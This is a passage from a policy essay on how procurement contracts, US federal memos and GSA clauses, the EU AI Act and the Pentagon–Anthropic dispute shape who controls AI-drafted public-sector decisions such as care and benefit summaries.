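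The opinion also relies on the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 case, which requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. The barristers argue that the Home Office has a heightened form of this duty and should measure how often the tools are wrong, whether they make decisions worse and whether they disadvantage particular groups, and should keep measuring after launch. Of the legal rules discussed here, this one comes closest to addressing who controls the decisions, because it would require the Home Office to find out how the drafts affect them.

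## Contracts and procurement: who can change what the drafts say

Suppose Mrs Hale's council discovers that its drafts have begun to leave out what relatives report. Its options depend on who caused the change. If one of its own staff reworded the prompt, a manager can have the old wording restored the same day. If the vendor changed how the tool searches files, the council has to ask the vendor, which may refuse unless the contract obliges it to agree. If the developer replaced the model, the council may have no contract with the developer.

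Public bodies buy much of their AI. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (2024) quotes the US senator Gary Peters, who said in 2023 that federal agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Experts think the share is higher in state and local government.

### Policy made by purchase

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that an agency buying a machine-learning system is making policy, usually without noticing. Their main example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate the risk that an offender would commit another crime. A defendant named Loomis challenged its use, partly because it took gender into account. The state replied that the software compared each offender with a group of the same gender, but no court established how this worked, even though the case reached Wisconsin's Supreme Court.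 Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had deliberated about using gender, and conclude that it left that choice to the vendor.

They blame how the law treats government purchases. Procurement rules promote fair bidding and good prices, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. The duty to consult the public on binding rules does not cover contracts, so a US benefits agency could, without consulting anyone, buy software that gives less weight to relatives' statements.

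Agencies often know very little about what they have bought. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study that asked 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and details of how it was developed. Most had no record of what problem the software was meant to solve.

Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat design choices as policy when those choices limit the agency's later discretion. The agency would then have to give reasons, take expert advice and involve the public. They write that governments currently "play no role in setting important policy" of this kind. That is a fair description of an agency that buys a finished drafting tool and never sees its instructions, but it is too strong for one that writes its own prompts. Such an agency can change the instructions in plain English, which Wisconsin could not do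 with COMPAS.

Even an agency with its own prompts controls only part of the result. Park describes three levels of control: the developer's training, the organisation's prompts and the user's questions. The organisation can act on the prompts and questions, but not the training. Park also draws on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which holds that no contract can cover every contingency, so control goes to whoever has the right to decide what it leaves open. A software contract is unlikely to specify how the model should paraphrase "manages with difficulty", so the developer or the prompt writers will decide.

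### Who can change a draft, and who would know

The three groups that share the label "system designers" have different powers. The table also includes the agency's managers and the approver for comparison.

| | Can change | Can usually see | Can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt writers | The agency's standing instructions | The agency's drafts, but not the instructions beneath their own | Very little, since they work for managers or a client |
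| Vendor | The document search, the layout, its own hidden instructions and often the choice of model | Its own changes and any notices from the developer | A client's request, unless the contract requires it |
| Model developer | The model's training, and how long each version stays available | Its own test results, but rarely an agency's drafts | Requests to retrain a model or keep an old one, and uses that its terms forbid |
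| Agency managers | The prompt and the choice of vendor | Patterns across drafts, if they measure them | The whole tool |
| Approver | One draft at a time | One file and its draft | One draft at a time |

The developer has the widest reach, since it can change drafts in thousands of offices at once. But it knows the least about individual cases, and it could not easily make one council give less home care. Prompt writers could do that with one sentence in the prompt, although a manager can overrule them and, if they are staff, discipline them. When prompt writers work for a contractor, as may be true of the Home Office's summary tool, the agency's control over them depends on the contract.

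Knowledge is also split between the developer and the council. The council has Mrs Hale's draft but may not know that the developer has changed the model, and the developer does not know what happened to the draft.

### What American agencies can ask to see

In April 2025 the White House (2025) released two memos, one on how federal agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. The first, summarised in AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, which it defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. AI that drafts refusals of benefits would qualify if approvers mostly sign the drafts they receive, but perhaps not if they treat each draft as one opinion among several. An agency therefore needs to know how much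 its staff rely on the drafts before it can tell which rules apply.

A third memo deals with what suppliers must disclose. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how to apply the order in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every supplier of a language model for four things:

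- the policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way to report outputs that break the principles

System prompts belong to a second tier of information, which an agency may request if it thinks this list is not enough. That tier includes instructions on how the model should respond when reliable information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation". Mrs Hale's file fits that description well, so an agency need never ask about the instruction that would matter most to her. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can also ask what prompts, filters or extra training the vendor has added.

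OMB gives agencies no general right to replace the prompts already in a system. It mentions tools that let a customer write instructions "additive to a base model's system prompts", so the supplier's text stays in place. If an agency added "Report what relatives have observed" to a hidden instruction to include only verified facts, the two would conflict, and the agency might not understand why its own instruction had so little effect. Many agencies also buy through resellers, and OMB concedes that whether they can learn about the model or alter it then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

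Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only as far as practicable. The neutrality principle also covers only judgements that developers encode intentionally, so it probably wouldn't cover the gap between men's and women's care summaries in Rickman's experiment, which nobody seems to have intended.

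The memo does show that a government can use its purchasing power to change what drafts say. Its truthfulness principle requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A model that complied would be less likely to turn "manages with difficulty" into "is able to wash and dress". This supports the view that people with formal authority can instruct the designers. But the instruction comes from people at the White House rather than from the official who signs the letter.

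### Notice of a new model

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies buy through, spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for language models. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. Under that draft, the government would have owned any system prompts submitted on its behalf, so an agency could have taken its prompt to a new vendor. The draft would also have required tools to show which documents they had retrieved, with links and excerpts. With such a record, Mrs Hale's council could have seen that the search never fetched her daughter's email.

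In June GSA published a revised version. It required suppliers to give 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing a model, and it extended the neutrality rule to system prompts and the sources a tool searches (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists four roles that the draft defined, including an "integrator", distinct from the developer, who adapts a model through system prompts, document sources and safeguards.

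Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft of GSA's AI clause, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). By then GSA had already conceded that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. If suppliers can win concessions from one of the largest buyers in the world, a single council can't expect them to accept whatever terms it sets.

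GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run its own automated tests and may suspend use of a model at any time. A supplier has seven days to report a material change that makes the model markedly more biased, less safe, less truthful or worse at its task. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, adds that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service and that GSA dropped the four role definitions.

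These are strong rights by the standards of software contracts, but the seven-day rule covers a change for the worse only if the supplier recognises it as one. A new model that writes shorter summaries and mentions relatives less often might look like an improvement in the supplier's tests. The supplier may also be unable to check the agency's own drafts, because both earlier versions of the clause restricted the supplier's staff from reading government data. That restriction protects claimants' privacy, but it leaves the agency as the only party likely to notice such a change.

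Testing is therefore more useful to an agency than notice. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, reads the final clause as combining notice with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer, and recommends the same structure for private contracts. The tests need not take much staff time. In the earlier example, switching models cut the share of borderline drafts that mention a relative's account from 60 to 45 per cent. About 100 drafts from each model would be just enough to distinguish that fall from chance. Detecting a fall to 57 per cent would take about 2,200 drafts from each, but a program could search them for that one fact so that staff would not have to read them all.

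### Suppliers' duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act (2024) puts duties directly on suppliers, whatever their contracts contain. The vendor of a drafting tool would normally be its "provider", meaning the party that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The agency would normally be the "deployer", because it uses the system in its work. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

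The Act classes some systems as high-risk, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits or help officials examine asylum claims. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build in logs and human oversight, and correct faults. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and tell the people affected that it is in use. A tool that performs only a preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk category, which could benefit the vendor of a summary tool. But the exemption does not apply if the tool profiles people, and a tool that assesses a claimant's health in its summaries may well do that.

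If an agency's staff configure a general chatbot to assess benefit claims, the agency may also change roles under the Act and become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have all of a provider's duties as well as the power to write the prompt.

Not all of these duties apply yet. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to give the companies that build on them up-to-date documentation of what the models can and cannot do. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The main duties for high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and asylum. On that timetable, the duties now in force fall mainly on the model developer, which gives its documentation to the vendor. The vendor might not pass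 it on to the agency.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most public dispute over who controls a government's AI concerns weapons and surveillance rather than casework. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic sought assurances that the department would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department refused any restrictions. According to the law firm Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told agencies to stop using its technology within six months. The government also ordered all federal agencies to stop using it.

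The courts have so far divided. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). As of mid-November the ruling stood.

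People who believe that designers hold the real power can cite the two judges in the majority, who accepted that a developer may keep influence over a model that a customer is already using. They can add that even the Pentagon could not get the terms it wanted from this developer. Those who believe that officials remain in charge can reply that the government stopped doing business with the developer, at civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon.

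The dispute offers little evidence for either side about the content of drafts. The ability to influence a model is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it to alter a decision. The parties argued about which tasks Claude could be used for, and a benefits office is unlikely to want either of the disputed uses. A refusal to do a task is also easy to notice, whereas a model that gave relatives' accounts too little weight might never cause a dispute because nobody would notice.

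GSA responded to this kind of conflict in its March draft, which barred a model from refusing a request because of its supplier's discretionary policies. GSA also specified there that this did not require anyone to retrain the model. A contract can fairly easily override a supplier's terms of service, but much less easily remove behavior the model learned in training.

The order to civilian agencies makes the dispute more relevant to casework. An office whose drafting tool ran on Claude would have had to change models because of a dispute about warfare. If the new model's drafts changed some of the office's decisions, the government would have caused that result, probably without considering the claimants, and nobody at the office, the vendor or Anthropic would have chosen it.

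### An agency that keeps the controls

The best reply to these worries is that an agency can write its own prompts, keep the model at a fixed version and test any replacement before adopting it. If it does all three, designers outside the agency can't change its drafts without its knowledge. This seems right, as long as the agency can also afford to switch suppliers when a replacement fails its test.

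The hardest part is keeping the model version fixed over time. A developer that hosts its own model will eventually retire it, and the agency must then accept a successor or find another supplier. The agency could instead run a published model on its own machines, as the Canadian child-welfare project studied by Moon and colleagues did, but the model would still have whatever leanings its original training gave it. American contractors also have a limited choice of published models. Will reports that GSA's final clause relaxes its rules on foreign control for models whose code and training data are public, but not for those with only public weights.

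Besides catching faults, testing requires managers to decide how much weight relatives' accounts deserve before they can judge whether a new model gives them too little. Managers would then be openly setting a policy that had been an accidental result of the old model. This is roughly what Mulligan and Bamberger ask agencies to do.

The managers would make it, however. Suppose 40 social workers used to decide for themselves how far to trust a daughter's email, and the head of service now approves one line in the prompt that decides it for all of them. The council keeps its authority, but some of it moves from the social workers to the head of service. That may be an improvement, because claimants are treated more consistently and the head of service answers to elected councillors. It may also be a loss, because the head of service, unlike the social worker, has not met Mrs Hale.

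A manager's approval of a line in the prompt also does not guarantee control over the policy. Prompt writers draft the line, know how the model tends to respond to it and explain it to a busy superior, who signs off on it. Like the developers at the Dutch traffic-fines agency, they could steer the policy without any power to decide it. A manager who reads only the prompt is poorly placed to stop this, and would have a much better chance after seeing how a change to the line affects the proposed outcomes in a fixed set of test files.
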